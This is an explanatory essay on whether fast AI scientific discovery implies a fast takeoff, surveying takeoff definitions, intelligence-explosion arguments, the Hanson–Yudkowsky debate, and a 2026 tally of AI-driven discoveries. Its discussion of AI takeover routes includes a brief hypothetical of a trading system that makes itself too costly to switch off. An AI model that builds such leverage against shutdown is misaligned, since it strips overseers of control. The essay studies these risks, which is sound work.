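# Does an AI's ability to make rapid scientific discoveries imply a fast takeoff?

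## What would it mean for discovery to imply a fast takeoff?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have begun to make scientific discoveries quickly. Many writers on AI risk conclude from this that AI will soon outpace the institutions meant to govern it.

Researchers use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and to predict a fast takeoff is to predict that this period will be short. The idea predates modern AI; the statistician I. J. Good argued for a version of it in the 1960s. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that takeoff speed underlies a wide range of disputes about AI risk. If a six-month lead in AI amounts to a lead of centuries in weapons, whoever holds it can probably dictate terms to everyone else. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*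 (2023) argues that a faster takeoff also leaves less time for clear warnings to appear, and less time to study systems that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous.

### The vocabulary

In this argument, a discovery is a correct result that nobody had before, such as a theorem, an algorithm, or a new battery material. Some discoveries are far harder to confirm than others. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, while a drug has to go through trials in people. A verifiable domain is a field where people can check a proposed answer easily and reliably.

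AI research is the work of making AI systems better, and it involves ideas, code, data, experiments and training. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, a proposal for cataloguing this work, lists "writing experiment code" and "deciding what experiment to run next" as examples, which require different abilities. Full automation means that AI does all of the work without human researchers. Experts disagree about how near that is. According to the report of a July 2025 workshop on the subject held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, some observers take the growing use of AI inside AI companies as a sign that full automation is on the way, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

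Compute is the computing power that developers use to train AI systems, run them and carry out experiments. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well on data, and running the model means putting it to work. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, so the computers used for training can later run many copies at once. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that reviewed Davidson's work, quotes his example of a developer that trains a human-level system with 10^32 operations over four months, or about 10^25 operations a second. If the developer then uses a tenth of those computers to run copies, and each copy needs 10^16 operations a second, it can run 10^8 copies, or 100 million artificial researchers.

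Software progress is improvement in AI with compute held fixed. Davidson (2024), in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, includes everything except compute, from better algorithms and data to better ways of prompting a finished model. Davidson guessed in 2023 that software accounted for about half of the previous five years' progress. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given level of performance has the same effect, at that level, as doubling the developer's chips, and it doesn't require building a factory.

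Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones. Even a process in which each cycle takes ten years counts. An intelligence explosion occurs when AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. A fast takeoff is a takeoff that lasts months or less.

### Three ways to measure speed

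In *Superintelligence* (2014), which established much of this vocabulary, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by the time from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond that of any human. AI Impacts reports his thresholds as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A three-month takeoff is therefore moderate in Bostrom's scheme, though most people who had to govern through it would probably call it fast.

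This measure is hard to apply because its start and end points are vague. Cotra calls both terms slippery, and points out that people who expect human-level AI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it. Measuring from a weaker system makes the takeoff look longer. Davidson measures from when AI could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks that people do to when it could readily do all of them. Tasks are weighted by what people earned from them in 2020, and "readily" means that switching to AI would pay for itself and take an organisation less than a year. Davidson's best guess, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, was that this period would last about three years, and that superintelligence would follow one to twelve months later. The same forecast therefore gives a takeoff of years or months, depending on the starting point.

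Growth in world output is a way to measure takeoff speed from outside the AI system. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test that many later writers adopted. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period that ends before the first single year in which output doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year and doubling in one takes 100%, compared with roughly 3% at present. Davidson generalises the test by dividing each doubling time by the next. If successive doublings take 24, 8, 2 and 1 years, the ratios are 3, 4 and 2. Davidson calls a ratio of 4 or more fast and a ratio of 2 or less slow. In the historical estimates he uses, no ratio since the year 1100 has exceeded 3.

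Davidson warns that output is a lagging measure of takeoff, so dangerous capabilities could exist long before they show up in economic statistics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of the fast view, debated the four-year test with Christiano in a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). His main expectation was that growth would stay near 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. If he is right, the test could not detect a fast takeoff before everyone was dead.

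It can also mislead in the other direction. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world in which AI improves gradually but is too small a part of the economy to affect total growth much until late on. Suppose AI accounts for 0.1% of world output and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Total output grows by about 4% in the second year, 7% in the third, 19% in the fourth and 58% in the fifth, and it more than doubles in the sixth. The first four-year doubling is still under way when the first one-year doubling begins, so this counts as a fast takeoff, even though AI's growth rate never changed.

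Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by technological progress. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the average pace of the past twenty years, each calendar year would bring in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft if AI took over all the intellectual work in them. If the number stays near one, there has been no meaningful takeoff. Ten is the "century in a decade" that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect advanced AI to reach or exceed.

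MacAskill and Moorhouse define progress more broadly than Cotra, though. They include scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances, and they average across fields. They say a century of progress could fit into a decade with no progress in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and a few similar subjects advanced far enough. Cotra counts physical technology. An AI that was brilliant at mathematics but useless to engineers could therefore produce a great deal of progress by MacAskill and Moorhouse's measure and almost none by Cotra's.

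Davidson distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact. Regulation or safety concerns might keep a very capable AI out of the economy for decades, so that its impact would lag far behind its capabilities. Or businesses might adopt each new generation faster than the last, so that impact would catch up quickly.

### Speed and continuity

Both fast and slow takeoffs can be either sudden or continuous, though people often use "fast" and "sudden" as if they meant the same thing. Astral Codex Ten illustrates the difference with Mount Everest, which is steep even though points a millimetre apart on its face differ very little in height. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, part of a textbook on AI safety, defines continuity by whether anyone could have predicted the next step from the trend so far.

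| | Continuous | Discontinuous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Ability grows by a steady percentage each year | Occasional leaps break up a gradual climb |
| Fast | Ability doubles in a month, then a week, then a day, along a predictable curve | Leaps come on top of a curve that is already accelerating |

If progress is continuous, developers can test a safety method on today's system with some confidence that it will carry over to the next one. But continuous progress can still be too fast to leave them time for testing.

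A smooth technical path can still have abrupt effects. Yudkowsky's example is the first nuclear reactor to sustain a chain reaction, in Chicago. An hour earlier, the same reactor could almost sustain one, but a reactor that falls just short produces next to no power. He accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denies that the predecessor's effects must have been only slightly smaller.

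The usual labels for takeoff speeds are confusing. In Christiano's "slow" takeoff, AI transforms the world over a few years and has large effects before superintelligence arrives, which few people outside the field would call slow. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead, but the old terms remain common.

### The argument in six steps

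Written out in full, the inference from discovery to ungovernable AI needs six claims.

1. AI makes discoveries quickly in some fields.
2. AI research is one of those fields.
3. Advances in AI research compound. Each one speeds up the search for the next by more than enough to make up for new ideas getting harder to find.
4. No scarce input, such as compute, data or human judgement, stops the acceleration early on.
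5. The resulting capability becomes power in the world, through technology, money, weapons or influence over people.
6. All of this happens faster than institutions can respond.

When the takeoff happens in this list depends on how it is measured. By Bostrom's measure, it could be over by step 4 if each round of improvement is short enough for the whole sequence to take only months. If it is measured by world output or physical technology, it also requires step 5. Whether step 6 happens depends on governments, companies and courts as much as on AI, so the result could differ between two countries with the same AI systems.

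Steps 2 to 4 describe a loop in which AI improves AI. Most discussion of fast takeoff concerns this feedback route. The discoveries involved need not be useful to anyone outside an AI company. A cheaper way to train models would be enough, as long as it led to a system that could find the next improvement.

The direct route skips the loop and goes from step 1 straight to steps 5 and 6. On this route, a single discovery matters for its own effects rather than for improving the AI. Physicists split the uranium nucleus in 1938 and the United States tested an atomic bomb in 1945, without any machine improving itself. MacAskill and Moorhouse name bioweapons, drone swarms and nanotechnology among the destructive technologies that rapid research might bring. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, imagines a system with no general intelligence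 that trades shares and arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful firms. In cases like these, institutions may fail to cope even though the AI is no more capable at the end than at the start, and so no takeoff has occurred in Bostrom's sense.

An AI could make scientific discoveries rapidly without speeding up AI development. Suppose an AI settles every open question in number theory, the study of whole numbers, in one summer. Suppose also that none of its proofs helps with training AI models, and that it is no better than existing tools at designing experiments on them. The company's next model would then take just as long to build and be no better than it would have been otherwise. Step 1 clearly holds in this case, but step 2 fails, so the discoveries do not lead to a fast takeoff through the feedback route.

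The direct route might still be open, depending on what the theorems were. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. If the summer's work included a practical way to factor them, governments would face an emergency even though AI research had not advanced.

### Entailment and evidence

Whether discovery "implies" a fast takeoff also depends on what "implies" means. In logic, one claim implies another if the second cannot be false while the first is true, so a single possible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to refute the implication. Yudkowsky uses this method in his exchange with Christiano, who had reasoned that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would transform the world almost as much. Yudkowsky describes a possible history in which the earlier system has 95% of the later one's technology but far less than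 95% of its impact. He stresses that he is not forecasting this history. It only has to be possible for the reasoning to be invalid. Similarly, the number-theory machine is a counterexample to the claim that step 1 alone entails a takeoff of any speed.

In ordinary speech, "imply" has a weaker meaning. Dark clouds imply rain, although it sometimes stays dry. In this sense, rapid discovery implies a fast takeoff if it is evidence for one, and a counterexample settles very little because even strong evidence can have exceptions. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable rapid discovery is if a fast takeoff is coming than if it isn't. Suppose someone gives a fast takeoff a 10% chance and thinks rapid discovery is three times as likely if one is coming. Seeing rapid discovery should then raise their estimate to 25%. If they think rapid discovery is equally likely either way,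 their estimate should stay at 10%, however impressive the discoveries are.

Another way to estimate the probability is to judge how likely each of the six steps is if all the earlier ones hold, then multiply. Six steps at 80% each give about 26% for the whole chain, which is much lower than most people would guess from looking at the steps one at a time. That figure covers only the feedback route, so the chance that AI overwhelms institutions by one route or the other must be at least as high. The estimate also changes with new evidence, and different discoveries bear on different steps. A proof in number theory mostly confirms step 1, while a new training method that an AI found unaided, and that made its successor better at finding the next, would bear on steps 2 and 3 as well.

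## Why did people first expect a scientifically able AI to take off fast?

The expectation goes back to an argument in I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any human at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

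Good's machine is by definition better than people at everything, including AI research. His argument therefore applies to an AI that is good at science only if it is also good at building AI.

### The missing premise

Even assuming a machine that meets the definition, Good did not say how much better each new machine would be. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) supplied the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

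Suppose the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and each later machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. The 49th machine is then more than 100 times as intelligent as the original human designers. Chalmers gives an example of how the thesis might fail, in which the gains shrink from 10% to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but none is ever more than about 21% more intelligent than the original human designers.

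Neither series has a timescale. At ten years per machine, the 49 machines would take almost five centuries. Chalmers expected the later steps to go quickly because the designers would be running on fast hardware, but he defended only the claim that each stage would take decades at most, which is far slower than a fast takeoff.

Chalmers supported proportionality with a single comparison. He suggested that Turing was only slightly better than an average person at designing machines, yet Turing's efforts led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is one observation from the very beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. The comparison also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, but many of Turing's contemporaries may have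 been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer.

Chalmers partly answered that second point by showing that the argument doesn't require general intelligence. It requires only one ability that amplifies itself. Programming might be one, if better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming. Other abilities, such as doing science or making weapons, then grow only to the extent that they correlate with the self-amplifying one. In this version, an intelligence explosion could produce skill at science even if that skill couldn't start one.

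### Evidence about the size of the returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the missing premise as an economic question about the "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI can use its cognitive work to make minds that are larger, faster or better designed, and the return is the extra cognitive work those minds can then do.

He illustrated the idea with the 1942 Chicago reactor, an example he later used against Christiano too. A reactor's k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In Chicago k reached 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and without them k would have been below 1. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006,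 the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The speed of growth depends on both the return and the delay before the next round. An AI that rewrites its own software can reinvest at once, while one that needs a new chip factory must wait years. Yudkowsky described three cases. If k is below 1, self-improvement dies out. If k is slightly above 1, AI adds to economic growth much as human inventors do now. If k is far above 1 and delays are short, an intelligence explosion follows. He used the reactor only as an illustration and looked for evidence elsewhere.

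He relied most on human evolution. Natural selection is slow and has no foresight, and it didn't get better at finding improvements as brains improved. If each improvement had been ten times as hard to find as the one before, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But it took about 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and about 1.8 million more to get to *Homo sapiens*.

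Brain size supports the same conclusion. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when more efficient neural wiring evolved, a smaller brain could have done the same work with less energy. Instead, human ancestors' brains grew to around four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better wiring must therefore have made additional brain tissue more valuable. Yudkowsky then asked what would happen if the designer improved along with the design. An AI could redesign its own software, whereas *Homo erectus* could not redesign its own genes. Evolution had worked in a steady way and raised intelligence at a steady pace, so he expected a process that kept improving to raise it faster and faster.

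This is reasonable evidence that minds did not become steeply harder to improve on the way up to the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above it. Fossil dates don't show how much cognition improved in each interval, and selection for intelligence probably became stronger over time. Humans may also owe much of their success to language, which lets knowledge build up across generations, and a species can acquire language only once. Yudkowsky accepted that our ancestors had crossed thresholds of this kind, but doubted that all the important ones were in the past.

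Chess gave him evidence in both directions. Each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points to a given program, so steady improvement takes exponentially more hardware. But chess software also improved a great deal. IBM's Deep Blue had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion operations a second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached about 3,200 on 2.4 billion. If the two ratings are comparable, Deep Rybka 3 would take about 95% of the points in a match against Deep Blue, using a fifth of the computing power. People made those software improvements, so they show that better algorithms were possible, but not whether an AI could have found them.

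The argument from Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, and then the engineers themselves start running on computers. The next doubling takes 18 months, but it also doubles the engineers' speed, so the one after takes 9 months, then 4.5, and the infinite series adds up to 36 months. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, published an argument of this type in 1985. Yudkowsky had been fond of the argument as a teenager, but by 2013 he no longer thought chips would play much part, because building a chip factory takes too long and he expected an AI to get more from existing hardware and better algorithms.

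He drew no general law from these cases, which follow several different growth curves. He conceded that his model made only vague, qualitative predictions and said the size of the returns was an open problem.

### From returns to a growth curve

Bostrom put the same problem into a formula in *Superintelligence*:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by quality, that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of takeoff depends on how the two change as the system improves.

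If a system with intelligence I does its own design work, optimization power is proportional to I. If recalcitrance stays constant, dI/dt = aI, where a is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially. It grows by the same percentage every year, but that percentage might be small. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/I, dI/dt = aI², and growth is hyperbolic. The percentage itself keeps rising, and the equation gives infinite intelligence after a finite time. In Bostrom's worked example, as Thorstad reports it, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures follow if outside researchers keep working at a pace that would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system starts to contribute when its own effort equals theirs.

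No real quantity becomes infinite, so hyperbolic growth has to break down at some point. Thorstad's example is a 1960 model that predicted an infinite world population by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued. Growth slowed long before that, but the population still rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, so growth that eventually slows can still produce a large change first.

Bostrom cited Moore's law and software progress as evidence that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving a system, falls as the system improves. If capacity doubles every 18 months while the design effort stays roughly constant, then each unit of improvement must take less effort, in inverse proportion to capacity. Thorstad replies that the effort did not stay constant. Economists have estimated that sustaining Moore's law took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971.

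He sees this as one case of a general rule that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, pharmaceutical companies got more than forty approved drugs for every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, but in the 2000s they got less than one. An AI researcher might work faster than a human one, but its discoveries would also get harder to make. Even a modest decline in productivity, repeated over many rounds of self-improvement, would add up to a large one.

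The best answer is that research can speed up even while ideas get harder to find, if researchers improve faster than the problems get harder. In Thorstad's own figures for chips, the work needed for each doubling rose 18-fold, but over the same decades the number of transistors on a chip grew by a factor of well over a million. The effort needed to add one more transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than 100,000. If transistor counts stand in for intelligence in Bostrom's formula, growth is proportional to about I^1.8. This is slightly weaker than Bostrom's I², but growth is still hyperbolic, as it would be for any power above 1.

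Thorstad's case then depends on a different claim, that intelligence does not grow in proportion to hardware, and he has better evidence for it. A survey he cites found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also points out that if intelligence did grow in proportion to transistor counts, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which few people would accept.

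A developer with twice the hardware can run twice as many copies of its AI instead of building one that is twice as clever. Davidson and a philosopher co-wrote a reply to recent sceptics, and this point became the main dispute when the philosopher presented the reply online in *rebooting the singularity*. A commenter objected that doubling an AI's thinking time does not make its results twice as good. The philosopher answered that accuracy on one task is the wrong measure because copies can work on separate tasks, and asked readers to imagine a laboratory that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava at will. Each new Ava would be as able as the first, whereas a laboratory that hires more people eventually has to settle for weaker candidates. The commenter replied that a company staffed by Avas would have all of her blind spots.

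Copying the AI avoids the objection about single tasks, but the thought experiment can't show how quickly the value of adding another copy falls.

Thorstad also argues against a more extreme takeoff than many forecasts predict, one in which growth continues until AI is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts that diminishing returns may do little to stop research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Davidson and his co-author draw on this difference by separating weak and strong versions of the hypothesis, and they argue that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for safety. If they are right, diminishing returns could limit how far a takeoff goes without preventing several months of very rapid progress.

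### Would one system pull away?

In many fast-takeoff scenarios, a single AI or a single company leaves everyone else behind. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, challenged this idea in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the exchange. "Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.

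Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that makes tools for improving tools. It keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better ones, and plans to emerge only when it can dominate most of the world's industries. He then asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. The team was many years ahead on what may have been the most powerful invention of the century. Yet the tools did not make the team exceptionally productive, even at improving them, and by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on "thousands of small insights" from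 a large community of builders and users, which no small team can produce alone.

He also listed conditions that make the gap between competitors larger or smaller. The gap grows if quality depends on a few crucial choices, or if winning once makes it easier to win again. It shrinks if quality depends on many small choices, if information leaks, or if rivals share technical standards or buy from one another. Hanson thought farming and industry spread widely mainly because information had become harder to contain.

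Yudkowsky thought the most important factor was how quickly a competitor can use its output in its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart's team had not. His later paper added that the outcome also depends on whether rivals can copy the improvements. Poorer countries can catch up because technology crosses borders, but chimpanzees could not catch up with human ancestors because they could not acquire those ancestors' genes. If AI systems differ so much that one cannot use another's improvements, a seven-day lead might grow until nobody could close it. Yudkowsky thought a single winner more likely, but he admitted that the open sharing of chess programs had moved him somewhat towards Hanson's view.

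Engelbart's failure is only one case, and it involved human engineers whose minds stayed the same. It is a good reason to doubt that clever tools are enough, but weaker evidence about an AI that can alter the system doing the research.

Hanson also thought takeoff could be fast. He thought the next change in the pace of economic growth might leave the world economy doubling every week to every month, which would be extremely fast by Christiano's world-output test. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mostly about who would gain. Even widely shared gains might not reach everyone, since AI systems could pass improvements to one another that human brains cannot adopt.

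### Would the acceleration start earlier?

Good began his argument with a machine that already surpassed people at everything, and he didn't consider the machines that would come before it. Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds starts with those earlier machines. He argued that someone will probably build an AI that is fairly good at research before anyone builds one that is extremely good at it. Developers will use the earlier AI because it is valuable, so research will already be moving faster when the better one arrives.

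Suppose that five improvements in AI would each take human researchers a year on their own, but AI assistance makes research 1.1 times as fast during the first improvement, then 1.5, 2, 4 and 10 times as fast during the next four. The improvements would then take about 11 months, 8 months, 6 months, 3 months and 5 weeks. Anyone keeping track would see the acceleration well over a year before the end. If all the assistance arrived at the last step, they would not. The last two steps would still take little more than four months together. Christiano's argument therefore implies more warning, but the final stage can be just as fast.

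Christiano also disputed the argument that human evolution is a precedent for a sudden jump, which rests on people being vastly better at technology than chimpanzees although the two species separated fairly recently. He replied that evolution wasn't selecting for engineering ability, which is partly why chimpanzees are poor at technology. AI developers do select for usefulness, so he expected them to find the intermediate levels of ability that evolution had skipped.

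Yudkowsky expected fewer useful intermediate levels. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* he predicted that a self-improving system would usually either stall without outside help or grow rapidly, with only a narrow range between the two. He agreed, though, that Good had set the starting point too high, and that the process would begin before Good's ultraintelligent machine existed. An AI would need to be good at building AI, but it could still be worse than people at much else, such as persuasion.

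### What remained to be measured

When Yudkowsky and Hanson were debating, AI did almost no AI research, so nobody could directly observe how much research ability a given improvement in AI produces. Economists now express this as the returns to research, r. Both sides had to argue from fossils, chess programs and the history of tools instead. Measuring r also requires separating the AI's contribution from the effect of additional researchers and chips. Bostrom's argument from Moore's law shows how easily a growing research effort can be mistaken for falling difficulty.

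The other unknown was whether gains would spread or concentrate. A researcher could measure this by how long rivals take to match the leader's best system, relative to the speed of progress. A company with a three-month lead has a small advantage if a generation of AI takes two years to build, but it is about six generations ahead if a generation takes two weeks.

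## How much has AI sped up discovery so far?

The first step of the argument is that AI makes discoveries quickly in some fields. The most direct test is to count discoveries over time and see whether they now arrive faster. Cunningham and Rush (2026) did this for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* In August 2026 they gathered public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible.

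Cunningham and Rush counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited an AI with it. They therefore didn't have to divide credit between the AI and the people using it, but a rise in discoveries could have some other cause. They had only about seven months of data after the breakpoint. AI agents collected and analyzed the data, and Cunningham and Rush expect that some mistakes survived their checks. Public records also leave out discoveries that AI companies kept private.

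### Software vulnerabilities

Reports of software vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit) rose most sharply. The table covers cURL (a tool for moving data across the internet), OpenSSL (an encryption library), the Firefox browser and Microsoft's products. The pace column assumes that the same rate continues for the rest of 2026.

| Software | Reported in 2025 | Reported in 2026 | Pace relative to 2025 | 2026 reports marked as AI finds |
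|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | about 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | about 11 times | 18 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | about 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | about 2.5 times | 26 |

Nearly half of the 2026 vulnerability reports for cURL and OpenSSL credit AI, but only about 1% of Microsoft's do. Either many people don't mention that they used AI, or something else also raised the number of reports. For example, companies may have spent more on searches without AI because they feared attackers who use it.

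More reported flaws do not necessarily mean more danger. In cURL, 12 of the 15 flaws AI found were of low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. But the number rated above low rose from 2 of 9 in 2025 to 14 in the first half of 2026 alone. According to the security company VulnCheck, the number of flaws that attackers are known to have used rose by 10% in the first half of 2026 over the previous six months, while all reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. Attackers sometimes take months or years to use a flaw, so the number known to have been used may still catch up.

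### Mathematics up to August

Mathematics probably sped up too, but it is hard to measure how much. Cunningham and Rush looked at five well-known lists of open problems, including the seven Millennium Prize Problems and a list of 100 problems by the mathematician Ben Green. By August 2026, people using AI had settled three entries on these lists that year. One was half of a problem on Green's list, and another was the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic disproved in three or more dimensions using the company's AI, Claude.

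These lists are too short to show a change in the rate of solutions. Mathematicians solved just under two of Green's problems a year from 2019 to 2025, so one or two extra could easily be chance. The mathematician Paul Erdős left many more problems, and people have solved them faster in 2026, with a surge of solutions credited to AI. But the recorded dates for those solutions are unreliable, and the record also shows a speed-up in 2024 that Cunningham and Rush can't explain.

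### Optimisation

The third group consists of seven series that track how efficiently people can do a fixed task. Cunningham and Rush found no clear acceleration in any of them.

Two of the seven are contests to train a small AI model as quickly as possible, which makes them the closest to AI research. In the nanoGPT contest, people train a language model to a set standard on fixed hardware. The time needed has fallen about 700-fold since 2019, but AI has made only five recorded contributions, which account for a fairly small share of the speedup. In the CIFAR-10 contest, where the model classifies images, an AI system holds the record. It cut the previous best time of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not an unusual gain for this contest.

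Stockfish, a chess program, gives the cleanest evidence. A tester plays every new version 20,000 times against the same old version on the same machine. Since 2013 the program has gained about 50 rating points a year, with no sign of a recent change in that rate. A language model is credited in only one of the program's accepted code changes, which made the program 0.6% faster.

For some of the other series, "no clear acceleration" mostly reflects a lack of data. Nobody has improved the record in the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text from Wikipedia, since October 2023. Gurobi, a commercial program for scheduling and similar problems, gets a new version once a year, and the 2026 version had not appeared. The sixth series tracks the best known solutions to a public library of the kind of problems Gurobi solves.

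The seventh concerns matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the computing in modern AI. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the schoolbook method takes about n^3 steps. Mathematicians had lowered the exponent from 3 to 2.3755 by 1990, and then progress nearly stopped. The six improvements after 2010 lowered it by only 0.0024 in total, to 2.371339 in 2024.

### What changed in the autumn

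Parts of this record went out of date within weeks. In August, Cunningham and Rush counted six of the seven Millennium problems as open. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the six, the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster published a stronger result in November. The Riemann hypothesis, which is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Millennium lists, was resolved the same day.

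On 6 October OpenAI released solutions to 372 open problems. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had made more progress in a day than in the previous three decades. He also noted that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, which implies that OpenAI tried more than 3,700.

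One of those solutions directly changes METR's findings. It lowered the matrix-multiplication exponent by about 0.12, to 2.25 or arbitrarily close to it. That drop is roughly fifty times the combined improvements from 2010 to 2024, so at least one of the seven flat series is no longer flat. However, the exponent describes how the work grows as the matrices become enormous, so lowering it doesn't necessarily speed up multiplication at the sizes AI developers use.

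### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a claim about a puzzle called 3-SAT, which Xu (2026) explains with switches in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*. Each rule in the puzzle names three switches and a position for each, and is met if at least one of the three is in its named position. The puzzle is to find out whether any setting of the switches meets every rule. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, including some in chip design and scheduling.

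Each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about a thousand, and a few hundred have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods avoid trying every setting, but the work still grew exponentially in all of them. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that it always would. Under their hypothesis, there is a constant c above zero such that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n switches, so each extra switch multiplies the work, on average, by at least 2^c, which is more than 1.

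OpenAI published a method that does. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the number of steps grows roughly as

2^(C · n · log log n / √log n)

where C is a constant. As n increases, the square root in the denominator outgrows the term above it, so the average factor per switch gets closer and closer to 1. The method also works for rules that name more than three switches, and it can count the solutions as well as detect them.

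OpenAI and Anthropic both announced refutations on 26 October. Anthropic reported that an internal version of Claude had found the central idea ten days earlier with no human input. Luck is a less likely explanation because AI from two companies solved the same problem in the same month.

OpenAI's proof came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Xu reports that OpenAI also asked Ryan Williams, a computer scientist at MIT, to lead the effort to understand and check the proof, and that Williams recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable, and the team produced a clearer one before the announcement. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) described another a month later.

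The refutation has no immediate practical use. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated how large a puzzle has to be before OpenAI's method does anything other than try every setting. Even the faster of its two versions needs at least 2^131,071 switches and rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store a puzzle that large. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) also reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every setting only for puzzles with more than 10^10,000 switches.

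The main effect is on theory. Computer scientists had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems must be hard. Those arguments no longer work, although their conclusions may still be true. The new method also doesn't help with every hard problem, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many switches.

### The Riemann hypothesis

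In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes up to any size stays as close as possible to its predicted value. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, but nobody could prove it.

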